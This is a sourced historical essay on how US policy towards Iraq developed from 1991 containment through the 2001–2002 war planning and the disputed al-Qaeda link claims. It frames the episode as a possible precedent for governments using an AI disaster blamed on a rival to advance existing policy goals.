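# The Iraq War after 9/11, the failed weapons intelligence, and what they suggest about an AI crisis blamed on a rival

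## Iraq policy before September 2001, and the terms used here

On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network of Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, whose government had no part in those attacks, and overthrew its president, Saddam Hussein. George W. Bush and his officials had told the public that Saddam held chemical and biological weapons, was working towards nuclear ones and might give some of them to terrorists. They were arguing for a preventive war, which is begun to stop a threat that might grow later rather than one that is imminent. The invading forces found neither large stockpiles nor active weapons programmes. *The Regime Change Consensus* (2019), the doctoral dissertation of the historian Joseph Stieb, gives 4,410 American military deaths in Iraq between 2003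 and 2011. For Iraqi civilians it cites a documented count of 120,026 dead and a household survey that estimated 405,000 excess deaths.

Since 2025 some writers on AI policy have treated the Iraq War as a precedent, arguing that a government could use an AI disaster blamed on a rival country to push through chip controls, data centres or military AI that its officials already wanted. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what American officials wanted from Iraq before the September 2001 attacks and how much they were ready to do to get it.

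### Containment

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out. When the fighting stopped on 28 February 1991, regime change (the removal of a foreign government as a policy goal) was not the declared American aim. That April, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to disclose its programmes for weapons of mass destruction (WMD, meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons), let outsiders dismantle them, and accept long-term monitoring. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme.

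These inspections were one part of containment, the policy towards Iraq from 1991, along with economic sanctions, no-fly zones over the north and south, and occasional air strikes. Stieb describes the purposes of containment as keeping Iraq's army weak, protecting its neighbours and minorities, destroying its WMD and, if possible, creating conditions in which Saddam might fall. The policy did rather well by those standards. Inspectors eliminated most of the weapons programmes, the army never recovered, and when Saddam threatened a neighbour, he backed down after the United States threatened him. But containment had no end date. By the mid-1990s Saddam had survived several internal challenges, and France, Russia and China were losing patience with sanctions.

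American critics of containment made two claims that are easily confused. They said that containment was failing, which was partly true as a description of events. They also said that it could never succeed against Saddam Hussein's government, because a totalitarian regime under such a ruler would always hide weapons and wait for its enemies to tire. Anyone who accepted this second claim had little reason to repair the policy, so some critics argued against sending inspectors back at all, because they believed inspections would only create a false sense of security.

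Defenders of containment had a case, though an unexciting one. Richard Haass, a foreign-policy scholar who later joined the Bush administration, called containment "a mechanism for management" and said it was not meant as a solution. The defence analyst Anthony Cordesman conceded that even perfect inspections could not stop some covert work. Michael O'Hanlon argued that Saddam was unlikely to attack any country the United States was clearly committed to defend, so deterrence would probably hold. In effect, they were asking politicians to accept a permanent risk from a man almost everyone in Washington detested, and the permanent cost of containing him.

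### The letter of January 1998 and the Iraq Liberation Act

From October 1997 Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, began to describe the danger in more alarming terms. In a television interview on 21 January 1998 he warned that "terrorists and drug runners and other bad actors" might collect weapons in Baghdad. Clinton voiced this fear more than three years before the September 11 attacks, and Bush later made it central to his case for war.

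Five days after that interview, Clinton received an open letter from the Project for the New American Century, a small Washington institute that William Kristol and Robert Kagan had founded the year before, according to the Clinton Library. Both were neoconservatives, a group that wanted the United States to use its military supremacy to spread democracy and defeat hostile governments. In the *Letter to President Clinton on Iraq* (1998), eighteen signatories called containment "dangerously inadequate". They wanted Clinton to be willing to take military action in the near term and to remove Saddam and his regime in the long term. They cited the danger to American troops in the region, to Israel and the moderate Arab states, and to the oil supply. They did not mention terrorism or ask for an invasion.

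Several signatories later held high office. Donald Rumsfeld became Bush's Secretary of Defense and Paul Wolfowitz his deputy, and both pressed for action against Iraq within days of the September 11 attacks. Richard Armitage, who also signed, became Colin Powell's deputy at the State Department and, like Powell, was among the more cautious officials. Signing the letter is therefore good evidence that someone wanted Saddam gone, but it does not reliably indicate what he would recommend in government.

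The letter was part of a wider campaign. Stieb identifies three groups that came together that winter: the neoconservative writers, a few congressional aides, and the Iraqi National Congress, an exile organisation under Ahmed Chalabi. One of the aides, Stephen Rademaker, wrote the first draft of what became the Iraq Liberation Act on 19 February 1998, after meeting Chalabi. Support reached well beyond neoconservatives. Democratic senators such as Robert Kerrey and Joseph Lieberman joined out of concern for human rights, and because Saddam's defiance was damaging the authority of the United Nations.

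On 1 May Congress provided $5 million for the Iraqi opposition. The Congressional Research Service (2003) records that a law of the same date also stated Congress's opinion that the money in that law should not pay for offensive operations against Iraq without specific authorisation. In August Congress declared Iraq in breach of its obligations. According to the legislative history in Iraq Watch's *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* (1998), the House passed the Act on 5 October by 360 votes to 38, and the Senate passed it two days later by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objected and there was no roll-call vote.

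Congress stated in the *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* that it "should be the policy of the United States to support efforts" to remove Saddam's regime and promote a democratic government in its place. The Act authorised modest aid, with $2 million for opposition broadcasting in the 1999 fiscal year and up to $97 million worth of equipment, services and training from Pentagon stocks. The President could choose not to provide any of it. Section 8 stated that, apart from this military assistance, nothing in the Act authorised the use of American armed forces. Randy Scheunemann, one of the Senate aides behind the bill, told Stieb that its backers included the clause to show they were not creating a back door to American intervention, which would have been far more controversial.

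Clinton signed the Act on 31 October without enthusiasm. In his *Statement on Signing the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* (Clinton 1998, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), he called the new powers "additional, discretionary authorities" and tied American support to what the opposition could actually use. Elizabeth Jones, then a senior official in the State Department's Near East bureau, recalled that her colleagues had tried to stop the bill because they all thought Chalabi was a charlatan. Kenneth Pollack, who joined Clinton's National Security Council staff in 1999, said that the administration obeyed the letter of the Act, "but in spirit we ignored it". The Iraqi National Congress received about $2 million worth of office equipment, management training and similar help, but no weapons, and only about 25 men turned up for training at a base in Poland.

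### The strikes of December 1998 and the loss of the inspectors

On the day Clinton signed the Act, Iraq announced that it was ending all cooperation with the inspectors. Clinton ordered strikes in mid-November, then called them off with the aircraft already on their way, because Iraq had promised to readmit the inspectors unconditionally. By 9 December Iraqi officials were blocking access to sites again.

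In Stieb's detailed chapter on the crisis, Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, reported on 14 December that Iraq was not complying and that he planned to remove his staff himself. Many accounts, including Stieb's introduction, state instead that Saddam expelled the inspectors. American and British forces attacked from 16 to 19 December in Operation Desert Fox, with 415 cruise missiles and 650 air sorties. Only 12 of the roughly 100 targets were related to WMD; the others included command centres, air defences and Saddam's palaces. William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, denied any intention to destabilise the regime. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Military Strikes Against Iraq*, Clinton cited the authorisation to use force that Congress had passed in January 1991. He did not need the Iraq Liberation Act, which would not have authorised a bombing campaign.

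The Pentagon estimated that the raids had set Iraq's missile development back by about two years, but American investigators concluded after the invasion that missile work had sped up once the inspectors left. The loss of information was more serious, because the UN's weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, and for almost four years analysts had no one on the ground to check the buildings in their satellite photographs. In December 1999 the Security Council created a successor to UNSCOM, but Iraq refused to admit it.

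By the end of 2000, the declared goal of the United States was regime change, but its actual policy was a weaker form of containment, which Iraq was partly evading. American and British pilots fought a low-level air war in the no-fly zones, at a cost of over $1 billion a year. The State Department estimated that Iraq's illicit revenue was at least $1 billion a year, compared with about $10 billion from oil before sanctions.

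In the book based on his dissertation, Stieb observes that few supporters of regime change called for an invasion before the attacks. Most who wanted more than sanctions favoured "rollback", in which Iraqi rebels would do the fighting under American air cover. A few days after their letter, Kristol and Kagan argued in the *New York Times* for ground troops, and Stieb lists them as one of only two exceptions.

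### The Bush administration's first eight months

Bush had campaigned for a tougher line on Iraq than Clinton's and against using the army to rebuild other countries. His National Security Council discussed Iraq at its first meeting, on 30 January 2001. Paul O'Neill, who was Treasury Secretary at the time and later lost the post, gave his papers to the journalist Ron Suskind. In January 2004 The Independent quoted O'Neill as saying that invading Iraq was "topic A" at that meeting and that the President's tone was "Go find me a way to do this".

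The tasks Bush assigned that day were more mixed than the quotation suggests. According to a passage of Suskind's book reproduced on the website 911plus, Bush told Powell to work on a new sanctions regime and George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, to improve the intelligence. Rumsfeld and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to examine military options, including how American ground forces might look in the north and south of Iraq. CNN's *O'Neill* (2004) reported that O'Neill soon complained that a "red meat frenzy" over the first excerpts had distorted his account. Rumsfeld called the idea of a bias towards war "a total misunderstanding". He had an interest in saying so, but the record of the following months supports him on the narrow point that nobody had chosen an invasion.

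That record shows two departments pursuing different policies. At his confirmation hearing, Powell described Iraq as "fundamentally a broken, weak country" with a third of its former military strength. He wanted to save containment by narrowing it. On 1 March, senior officials gave him the job of refocusing UN sanctions on weapons, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September 2000 to September 2001*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. His "smart sanctions" would have let ordinary trade resume while the UN kept control of Iraq's oil revenue and blocked military goods. That would have made it less plausible for Saddam to blame sanctions for the suffering of Iraqi civilians. Russia, which earned billions from trade with Iraq, threatened a veto, and Powell gave up in the summer.

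That spring, Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon drafted "A Strategy to Liberate Iraq." The paper assumed that containment would inevitably weaken and proposed a return to rollback, with American air power protecting an insurgency under the Iraqi National Congress. Wolfowitz argued for the plan, adding that terrorism sponsored by Iraq was an immediate threat, but Powell and the CIA disagreed. Bush did not choose between them.

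Stieb's account suggests several reasons why no invasion was in prospect. The uniformed military had long regarded an invasion as the only sure way to remove Saddam, so it was clear what removing him would take, and neither the public nor Congress was asking for it. The intelligence agencies had judged in 1999 that Iraq's armed forces were slowly weakening, although by early 2001 they were also warning of rampant cheating on the sanctions. The new administration was also occupied with the collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, Rumsfeld's plans to modernise the armed forces, and missile defence. In July the Project for the New American Century was complaining about Bush's Iraq policy much as it had about Clinton's. Bush had ordered a review, which his officials were still working on in September. On 5 September Rumsfeld wrote to Powell: "We simply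 must get a policy for Iraq settled fast."

### Kingdon's account of agenda setting

Political scientists have a standard way of describing a proposal like this, with many supporters but no prospects. John Kingdon developed it from interviews in the late 1970s with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, and published it in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why some ideas suddenly get serious attention after years of neglect.

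Kingdon argued that three processes, which he called streams, run side by side in government, each largely at its own pace. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as needing action because a statistic worsens, complaints pile up, or a focusing event occurs. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and visible event that pushes an issue to the top of the agenda. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, congressional offices and lobby groups write and revise proposals, often for years and often with no particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the public mood. Major change becomes likely when the three streams meet in a policy window, a short period when a previously blocked proposal can pass.

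In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs join the streams when a window opens. These are advocates who have a proposal ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to. In his example, supporters of urban mass transit first promoted federal funding for buses and subways as a cure for traffic congestion. When the environmental movement rose, they presented the same programme as a cure for air pollution, and after the oil shocks of the 1970s, as a way to save fuel.

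The story involves no dishonesty. Subways do relieve congestion, cut pollution and save fuel, and someone who believes in them will naturally point to whichever benefit people care about that year. So when a proposal is older than the problem it is meant to solve, that alone is weak evidence of bad faith, in Iraq or anywhere else. The model does explain timing. In August 2001 the policy stream held a well-rehearsed argument for removing Saddam, backed by a law, while the problem stream held only a chronic nuisance. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, later applied the model to the decision to invade.

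Kingdon's idea of a policy window needs some care when applied to war and peace. Kingdon studied domestic programmes that had to pass through many committees, which could actually stop a proposal. A president has far more freedom to set the agenda in foreign policy, and can keep a window open longer by talking about the issue. Windows are also much easier to recognise afterwards than to forecast.

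### National Intelligence Estimates

Arguments about Iraq's weapons came to rely on National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which are written judgements agreed among the US intelligence agencies, with dissents recorded. The National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts, produces them. In 2002 the Council answered to the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA.

The process usually starts with a request from the White House, a department, a military commander or Congress. A national intelligence officer, the Council's specialist for a region or subject, writes terms of reference that set out the questions, and the agencies comment on them. One or more analysts then write a draft. Representatives of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department (on nuclear matters) and other agencies meet to go through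 it, sometimes line by line. The agency heads, chaired by the Director, approve the final text. Most estimates take months, though the Council can produce one in weeks if it must.

When the representatives disagree, they can soften the wording until everyone accepts it, which leaves a vague sentence that hides the disagreement. Or an agency can insist on its own view, which then appears under its name in a footnote or a separate passage. Someone who reads only the key judgements at the front of a long classified document will miss a dissent in the body. Agreement can also mislead, because the agencies draw on many of the same reports, and six agencies may agree on the basis of one informant's claims.

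In an April 1999 estimate, which Stieb cites, the agencies expected Iraq's conventional forces to keep declining slowly as long as sanctions and the arms embargo lasted, and judged that smuggling would not reverse the trend. Other assessments from those years put Saddam nearly a decade away from a nuclear weapon and the means to deliver it. The agencies were more worried about biological weapons. They suspected that Iraq was reviving its programme but could not tell whether it had produced anything. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons was far more alarming, and the dispute about it has largely been over politicisation, which means distorting intelligence judgements, or their presentation, to suit a policy.

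### Redirection

Redirection is the use of a crisis to advance a goal that predates the crisis and would do little to prevent a recurrence. Better airport screening, for example, met only the first condition. In 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore recommended higher standards for the companies that screened airline passengers, but little came of it. In November 2001 Congress gave the screening to a new federal agency. The hijackers had carried their knives through that screening, and improving it could directly help stop others from doing the same, so this was a reasonable use of a policy window. If officials think of a goal only after a disaster and it would do nothing to prevent another, it meets only the second condition, and they have made a mistake.

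The definition does not depend on sincerity. An official who honestly believes that an old project answers a new danger is still redirecting the response if that belief is wrong on the evidence available at the time. The term is therefore easier to apply than an accusation of lying, because it requires dated documents and a judgement about cause and effect, but not knowledge of anyone's private thoughts. The judgement is the harder part, because people who want a measure can nearly always describe some way it might prevent a repeat, and the dispute is then over how likely it was to work that way.

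The letter and the Act of 1998 show that regime change in Iraq meets the condition about age. They are weaker evidence that an invasion meets it, because hardly anyone had proposed one. Whether removing Saddam would have done much to prevent another attack like that of 11 September depends on whether he had worked with al-Qaeda and whether he had weapons to give it.

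## From the attacks to a war plan, September 2001 to August 2002

### Rumsfeld's orders at 2:40 p.m.

On the afternoon of 11 September, Donald Rumsfeld was asking whether to strike Iraq as well as al-Qaeda. At 2:40 p.m., about five hours after a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, Stephen Cambone, the Pentagon official responsible for crisis planning, wrote in his notes that Rumsfeld wanted "best info fast" to judge whether it was "good enough" to hit Saddam Hussein "at same time", and not only Osama bin Laden. CBS News first reported this a year later in *Plans For Iraq Attack Began On 9/11*.

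The intelligence Rumsfeld had by then concerned bin Laden. Just after noon, George Tenet of the CIA had told him about an intercepted call in which one of bin Laden's men in Afghanistan spoke of "good news" and another target still to come. Rumsfeld thought it too vague to act on. The CIA then reported that three names on the airliners' passenger lists belonged to suspected al-Qaeda operatives.

A law student, Thad Anderson, obtained the notes under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2006. The Pentagon confirmed that Cambone had written them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blogger bares Rumsfeld's post-9/11 orders* (2006). Rumsfeld also cites them in the endnotes to his memoir, listed in The Rumsfeld Papers' *The Agony of Surprise*, so their authenticity is not in doubt. In the fuller text, Rumsfeld says it is "hard to get good case" and tells the Pentagon's lawyer to ask "PW",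 almost certainly Paul Wolfowitz, for additional support on a connection with bin Laden.

The notes prove that Rumsfeld thought of Saddam before he had any evidence against him, and that he looked for evidence from a colleague who had wanted Saddam removed for years. They do not prove that he had an invasion in mind, since hitting Saddam "at same time" could as easily mean air strikes. His order also depended on the information being good enough. CBS took another line, "Sweep it all up. Things related and not", to mean that Iraq's guilt did not matter to him. In the fuller text, though, those words follow a remark about near-term targets, and they may only describe how widely he wanted his staff to search. *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official 2004 report, gives Rumsfeld's explanation that he was considering Saddam, bin Laden or perhaps someone else as the culprit, which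 is self-serving but fits the wording of the notes.

The notes also don't show anything about President George W. Bush, who was on his way to an air base in Nebraska at 2:40. At a video conference about half an hour later, Tenet told him that the early signs all pointed to al-Qaeda.

### Bush asks about Iraq

Bush told the nation that evening that he would "make no distinction" between the terrorists and those who harboured them. Under this rule a government could become a target without having planned an attack. At a small meeting after the speech Rumsfeld urged Bush and his advisers to think broadly about who might have sheltered the attackers, and named Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Iran.

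Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, wrote that Bush approached him and some of his staff the next evening. "See if Saddam did this," Clarke recalled him saying. "See if he's linked in any way." Bush told the Commission that he thought Clarke had the details wrong, but said he might well have asked him about Iraq at some point. He said he had suspected Iraq because it had been an enemy for 11 years and was the only place where American forces were still in regular combat. As a former pilot, he had also thought some of the flying was too skilful for amateurs, especially the dive into the Pentagon. He had wondered about Iran as well.

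It was Bush's job to ask who had attacked the country, and Clarke's story shows little more than that Iraq came quickly to his mind. How Bush responded to the answer matters more. On 18 September Clarke's office told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in a memorandum that there was no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks. Rice's senior staff member on Afghanistan agreed.

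### Camp David and the decision on Afghanistan

Bush met with his advisers at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, on 15 and 16 September. In a paper for the meeting, Defense Department officials proposed three initial targets: al-Qaeda, Iraq, and the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden. They classed only al-Qaeda and Iraq as strategic threats, and cited Iraq's long involvement in terrorism and its interest in WMD.

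Rice remembered Rumsfeld asking what to do about Iraq and Wolfowitz arguing for a strike in "this round" of the war on terrorism. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, told the Commission that Wolfowitz saw Iraq as the ultimate source of the terrorist problem but could not justify his belief that it was behind the attacks. Powell thought Wolfowitz was "using this event as a way to deal with the Iraq problem". That comes close to a definition of redirection, but Powell was Wolfowitz's main opponent on Iraq and was speaking after the invasion. Wolfowitz's memoranda from that week suggest that he really did suspect Saddam.

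He lost the argument at Camp David. In memoirs quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002*, Tenet recalled an informal vote of four to none against including Iraq in the immediate response, with Rumsfeld abstaining, and Bush recalled that Powell and Tenet both advised against it. Vice President Dick Cheney agreed that the United States had to deal with Saddam, but said that "now is not a good time to do it", because the campaign would lose momentum. Cheney objected only to the timing, and his objection would lapse once the war in Afghanistan was going well.

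Bush told Rice on 16 September that the focus would be Afghanistan, but he still wanted plans for Iraq in case it took some action or the administration eventually found that it had been involved in the attacks. The next day he ordered the Defense Department to be ready to deal with Iraq if it acted against American interests, with plans that might include occupying its oil fields.

Wolfowitz kept pressing his case in a memorandum to Rumsfeld on 17 September, headed "Preventing More Events". He wrote that even a 10 percent chance that Saddam was behind the attacks would justify giving the highest priority to eliminating that threat. He put the odds at "far more" than one in ten, citing Saddam's praise for the attacks and theories that Iraq had been behind the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The reasoning resembles the case for paying heavily for insurance against a small chance of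 a very large loss. It greatly lowered the standard of proof, but it still depended on Iraq's possible part in the attacks.

Bush held to his decision for the next two months. On 20 September he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that Iraq was not the immediate problem. Bush added that some of his officials disagreed, but the decision was his. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, which ran American forces in the Middle East and Central Asia, had asked in the summer for permission to do more planning on Iraq, and he asked again shortly after the attacks. Bush refused both times.

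### The order to update the Iraq plan

*The Iraq War* (2010), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, reports that Rumsfeld asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for Iraq options on 29 September. He did so without waiting for the president, eight days before the bombing of Afghanistan began. The options had two aims, finding WMD and changing the regime. For regime change, he had in mind 250,000 troops and a campaign of one or two months.

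The Taliban fled Kabul on 13 November. On 21 November Bush told Rumsfeld to start updating the contingency plan for war with Iraq and to keep the work secret. The existing plan called for about 500,000 troops and a build-up of about seven months. Rumsfeld rejected both figures as too high.

On 27 November Rumsfeld flew to Tampa, Florida, to brief Franks alone. He took talking points he had prepared with Wolfowitz and Feith, which open with "Focus on WMD" and go on to the "decapitation" of the Iraqi government and an "influence campaign" with no start date. Under the heading "How start?", they list ways a war might begin. Saddam might move against the Kurds in northern Iraq, the United States might find that he was connected to the September attacks or to the recent anthrax letters, or there might be a dispute over weapons inspections. Beside the last is the note "Start now thinking about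 inspection demands."

The National Security Archive treats the list as a search for a pretext. A milder reading is possible, because planners often set out the circumstances in which they might have to fight, and two months earlier Bush had asked for plans in case Iraq acted or turned out to be involved. The inspections item is harder to explain in this way, because the United States could influence what inspectors demanded and when, but could not control whether Saddam attacked the Kurds or had a link to the September attacks. The note shows that officials were thinking about inspections as a possible route to war a year before any inspector returned, though it does not prove that they planned to provoke a refusal.

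Much of the scheme came from the rollback plans of the 1990s, including Rumsfeld's proposals to recognise and protect a provisional government and give it Iraq's frozen assets and the revenue from captured oil fields. The size of the American force was new. By August 2001 the CIA officer in charge of covert work on Iraq had concluded that a coup would fail and that only a full invasion would remove Saddam. *With CIA Push, Movement to War Accelerated* (Woodward, 2004) describes Cheney asking Tenet on 2 January 2002 for a briefing on what the agency could do in Iraq.

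None of this was public. A Time reporter who flew to Tampa with Rumsfeld recalled that nobody mentioned Iraq at the press conference after the meeting. On 3 December, in a short memo listed by the National Security Archive, Rumsfeld told Wolfowitz to "get a team together" and prepare the argument for whatever the United States did after Afghanistan. On 28 December, Franks presented Bush with a concept for an invasion. According to Franks's memoir, Bush said he was optimistic that diplomacy and international pressure could disarm Iraq, but wanted other options if they failed.

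### What Iraq might give to terrorists

That autumn, the officials who wanted to act against Iraq became less concerned with whether it had helped with the attacks and more concerned with what Saddam might one day give to people like the hijackers. According to Feith's later account, Rumsfeld reasoned before the Tampa meeting that the chief danger in the wider war was that an extremist group would obtain a biological or nuclear weapon. Saddam's record made him a possible supplier, so Rumsfeld thought a campaign against Iraq should concentrate on WMD.

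The argument for war started from the hijackers' willingness to die and to kill as many people as they could. Men like these would presumably use a biological or nuclear weapon if they had one, and a threat of retaliation would not stop them, because they had no country to lose. A hostile government could supply such a weapon in secret and hope that nobody would trace it. Deterrence had worked on Saddam because the United States knew where his army and palaces were and could strike them, but it might not work if he could attack through someone else. Waiting for proof was also dangerous, since the proof might come only with the attack. By this reasoning, a government's hostility, weapons and terrorist contacts could justify war even if it had no part in the 11 September attacks.

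The anthrax letters made the danger look less hypothetical. In September and October 2001, someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. A few months earlier, a group of American research institutes had simulated a germ attack on the United States in an exercise called Dark Winter, which the Rumsfeld Papers' *War President* lists among the sources for Rumsfeld's memoir. The real attack involved a small quantity of material and no known sender, which fit the assumptions of the supply argument. The FBI eventually concluded that an American army scientist had sent the letters, though he died before any trial. It is hard to say how much the letters changed any one official's mind, since the hijackings had already alarmed the same people. But the talking points of 27 November show that senior officials still thought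 Iraq might have been involved in the letters.

This way of thinking spread beyond the people who had signed letters about Iraq in 1998. Blair, who had not campaigned for regime change, came to believe that the risk of terrorists obtaining WMD changed how governments should view the threat from Iraq, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, January to April 2002*. Rice described similar fears to the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, when he visited Washington early in 2002.

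The argument was weakest on Saddam's motive. He would have had to give his most valuable weapons to a group he did not control, whose leader resented his secular government, and trust that the Americans would never find out. For a ruler who had backed down when the United States threatened him, that was a very large gamble. Supporters of war replied that he had miscalculated before, most obviously over Kuwait, and that a single mistake might now destroy a city. They had little to offer on how likely that was. The argument also applied to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which were hostile to the United States and had weapons programmes of their own. The case for beginning with Saddam rested partly on older grievances and on the belief that American forces could beat his army easily.

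### From the "axis of evil" to West Point

Bush took the argument to the public in his State of the Union address on 29 January 2002. He called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil" and said they "could provide" their weapons "to terrorists". Nine days later Franks briefed him on the latest version of the invasion plan and advised that the best time for a campaign was from December to March or April. On 12 February Powell told a Senate committee that the president had no invasion plan on his desk. Within days Bush signed an order authorising covert operations against Iraq.

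On 1 June 2002 Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that if the country waited for threats to materialise fully, "we will have waited too long". Officials called this pre-emption, a word that had traditionally meant striking first against an imminent attack, which many lawyers accept as self-defence. Iraq was not about to attack anyone, so applying the doctrine there meant preventive war. Soon afterwards Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting in Brussels that "absolute proof cannot be a precondition for action" (National Security Archive 2010).

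On 29 August, analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau set out the objection in a paper on the problems of justifying a war. They wrote that modern opinion regarded only defensive wars as just, so the United States would need persuasive evidence that Iraq had weapons and intended to use them, and it would have to try inspections first. They added that much of the world thought Washington had no interest in inspections resuming.

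### The Downing Street memorandum

British officials followed the American debate closely, because Blair expected to have to decide whether to join in. A paper for him in March 2002 set out options that ran from support for Iraqi rebels to a ground invasion, and concluded that only an invasion could be relied on to remove Saddam. It found no recent evidence of Iraqi complicity in international terrorism and no existing legal authority for an attack. That month the British ambassador, Christopher Meyer, had Wolfowitz to lunch. Meyer (2002) reported to London in *The Meyer Memo* that he had told Wolfowitz Britain backed regime change, "but the plan had to be clever".

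On 23 July Blair met his senior ministers, military chiefs and intelligence advisers in Downing Street. *The Secret Downing Street Memo* (Rycroft, 2002), the minutes taken by a foreign-policy aide, records what Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, reported about his recent talks in Washington. Dearlove said that officials there now saw military action as inevitable. He said Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and justify it by the combined danger of WMD and terrorism, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". He also reported that the National Security Council had no patience with going through the UN, and that there was little discussion of what would happen after an invasion.

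The minutes became famous when the *Sunday Times* published them in May 2005. They are strong evidence of what a well-informed ally believed eight months before the war, since Dearlove had no obvious reason to mislead his own prime minister. They are weaker evidence of what went on inside the American government, because they are one aide's summary of Dearlove's impressions. The Christian Science Monitor's *What the 'Downing Street' memos show* reported that some readers found the memoranda vague. "Fixed" might mean rigged, but a British official could also use it to mean that the Americans were attaching facts to a policy already chosen. Both are bad practice, though only the first is fabrication. The minutes also record officials worrying about what would happen if Saddam used WMD on the first day of a war, so those present do not seem to have thought the weapons were invented.

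Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, agreed that Bush seemed to have made up his mind, even if he had not settled the timing. But Straw called the case for war "thin". He said Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and had less WMD capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. Straw proposed an ultimatum on inspections, which he said would also help with the legal justification for using force.

### When Bush decided

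In their analysis for the National Security Archive's collection on 2002, John Prados and Christopher Ames found no sign in the declassified record that senior American officials ever seriously considered an alternative to war. They suggest that Bush either made the decision privately and very early, or never formally made it and let the planning carry him along. Rumsfeld's memoir, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Rumsfeld Confirms Archive Analysis* (2011), lends some support to the second possibility, because he does not recall Bush ever asking him whether going to war with Iraq was right. Pfiffner (2008), in *Decision Making, Intelligence, and the Iraq War*, contrasts the Iraq decision, which was spread over a year or more, with the attack on Afghanistan, which Bush discussed with his advisers and clearly decided on within days.

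A fair amount of evidence suggests that Bush had not made a final decision to go to war in 2001. He had overruled Wolfowitz, turned down Franks and told Blair that Iraq could wait. In his memoir, he writes that he decided on 16 September 2001 to deal with Iraq through diplomacy unless he received definitive evidence tying Saddam to the attacks. He published that account in 2010, when he had good reason to stress his patience, but it agrees with what Rice told the Commission about their conversation that day. Blair told his cabinet at the end of February 2002 that they were "a long way off taking decisions". After meeting Bush at the president's Texas ranch in April, Blair told an adviser that Bush had accepted that American policy would have to adjust if Saddam let inspectors in.

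Bush's public and private remarks hardened that year. Just before Blair's visit in April, Bush told a television interviewer, "I made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." At the end of June he signed a directive to begin moving forces to the Persian Gulf. When Richard Haass, a senior adviser to Powell, raised his doubts about Iraq with Rice in early July, she replied that the president had made up his mind. Yet Woodward reports in *Plan of Attack* that Rice dated the decision to the holidays at the end of 2002, when Bush told her, "We're going to have to go to war."

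The two dates are compatible if Bush had decided by the summer that Saddam must go, and by the winter that nothing short of invasion would remove him. In that case, the November 2001 order was only for a plan. It still affected what followed, because each briefing made an invasion more feasible while nobody in Washington put comparable work into inspections. On 5 August 2002 Bush's advisers went through the full war plan at the White House, and two days later the CIA finished a study of what the occupations of Germany and Japan implied for Iraq. Bush had not yet agreed to take the matter to the United Nations.

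## The claim that Iraq worked with al-Qaeda

By August 2002 Bush's advisers had a war plan and were warning that Saddam might one day arm terrorists. The warning would be far more persuasive if Saddam was already working with al-Qaeda, and in the months before the invasion Bush and his officials repeatedly told the public that he was.

Claims linking Iraq to terrorists were of three kinds, which needed different evidence. Showing that Iraq took part in the 11 September attacks required some trace of Iraqi planning, money or foreknowledge. Showing that Iraq had a working relationship with al-Qaeda required proof of training, shelter or supplies, which could exist even if Saddam had known nothing about the attacks. The claim that Saddam might one day help terrorists was a forecast that almost nothing in the record could refute.

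### What the intelligence agencies believed

In June 2002 the CIA finished *Iraq and al-Qa'ida: Interpreting a Murky Relationship*, a paper for senior officials. The agency's head of analysis later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) that she had asked the writers to "lean far forward" and stretch the evidence as far as it would go. Even so, they concluded that Saddam and bin Laden behaved like rival intelligence services, each trying to exploit the other. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, wrote in July that nobody had established compelling evidence of direct cooperation.

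The agencies did believe that the two sides had met. In January 2003 the CIA counted at least eight direct meetings since the early 1990s from sources it considered reliable, and several dozen direct or indirect ones from weaker sources. After the invasion, investigators could confirm only one. In early 1995 Faruq Hijazi, a senior Iraqi intelligence officer, met bin Laden in Sudan, with orders from Saddam to listen and promise nothing. Bin Laden asked for an office in Iraq, Chinese sea mines, military training and radio time for a Saudi preacher. According to Hijazi, Saddam refused everything except possibly the broadcasts. According to a captured document that the DIA considers authentic, Iraq wanted to "leave the door open" to cooperation. But Saddam refused to see an al-Qaeda envoy who came to Baghdad in 1998 and again in 2002.

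Supporters of the war thought the committee had been selective. The Washington Examiner's *How Bad Is the Senate Intelligence Report?* criticizes the senators for leaving out Abdul Rahman Yasin, who admitted mixing the chemicals for the 1993 World Trade Center bomb and then fled to Iraq. This is a fair point about whom Saddam was willing to have in his country, but it is weak evidence of joint operations with al-Qaeda eight years later.

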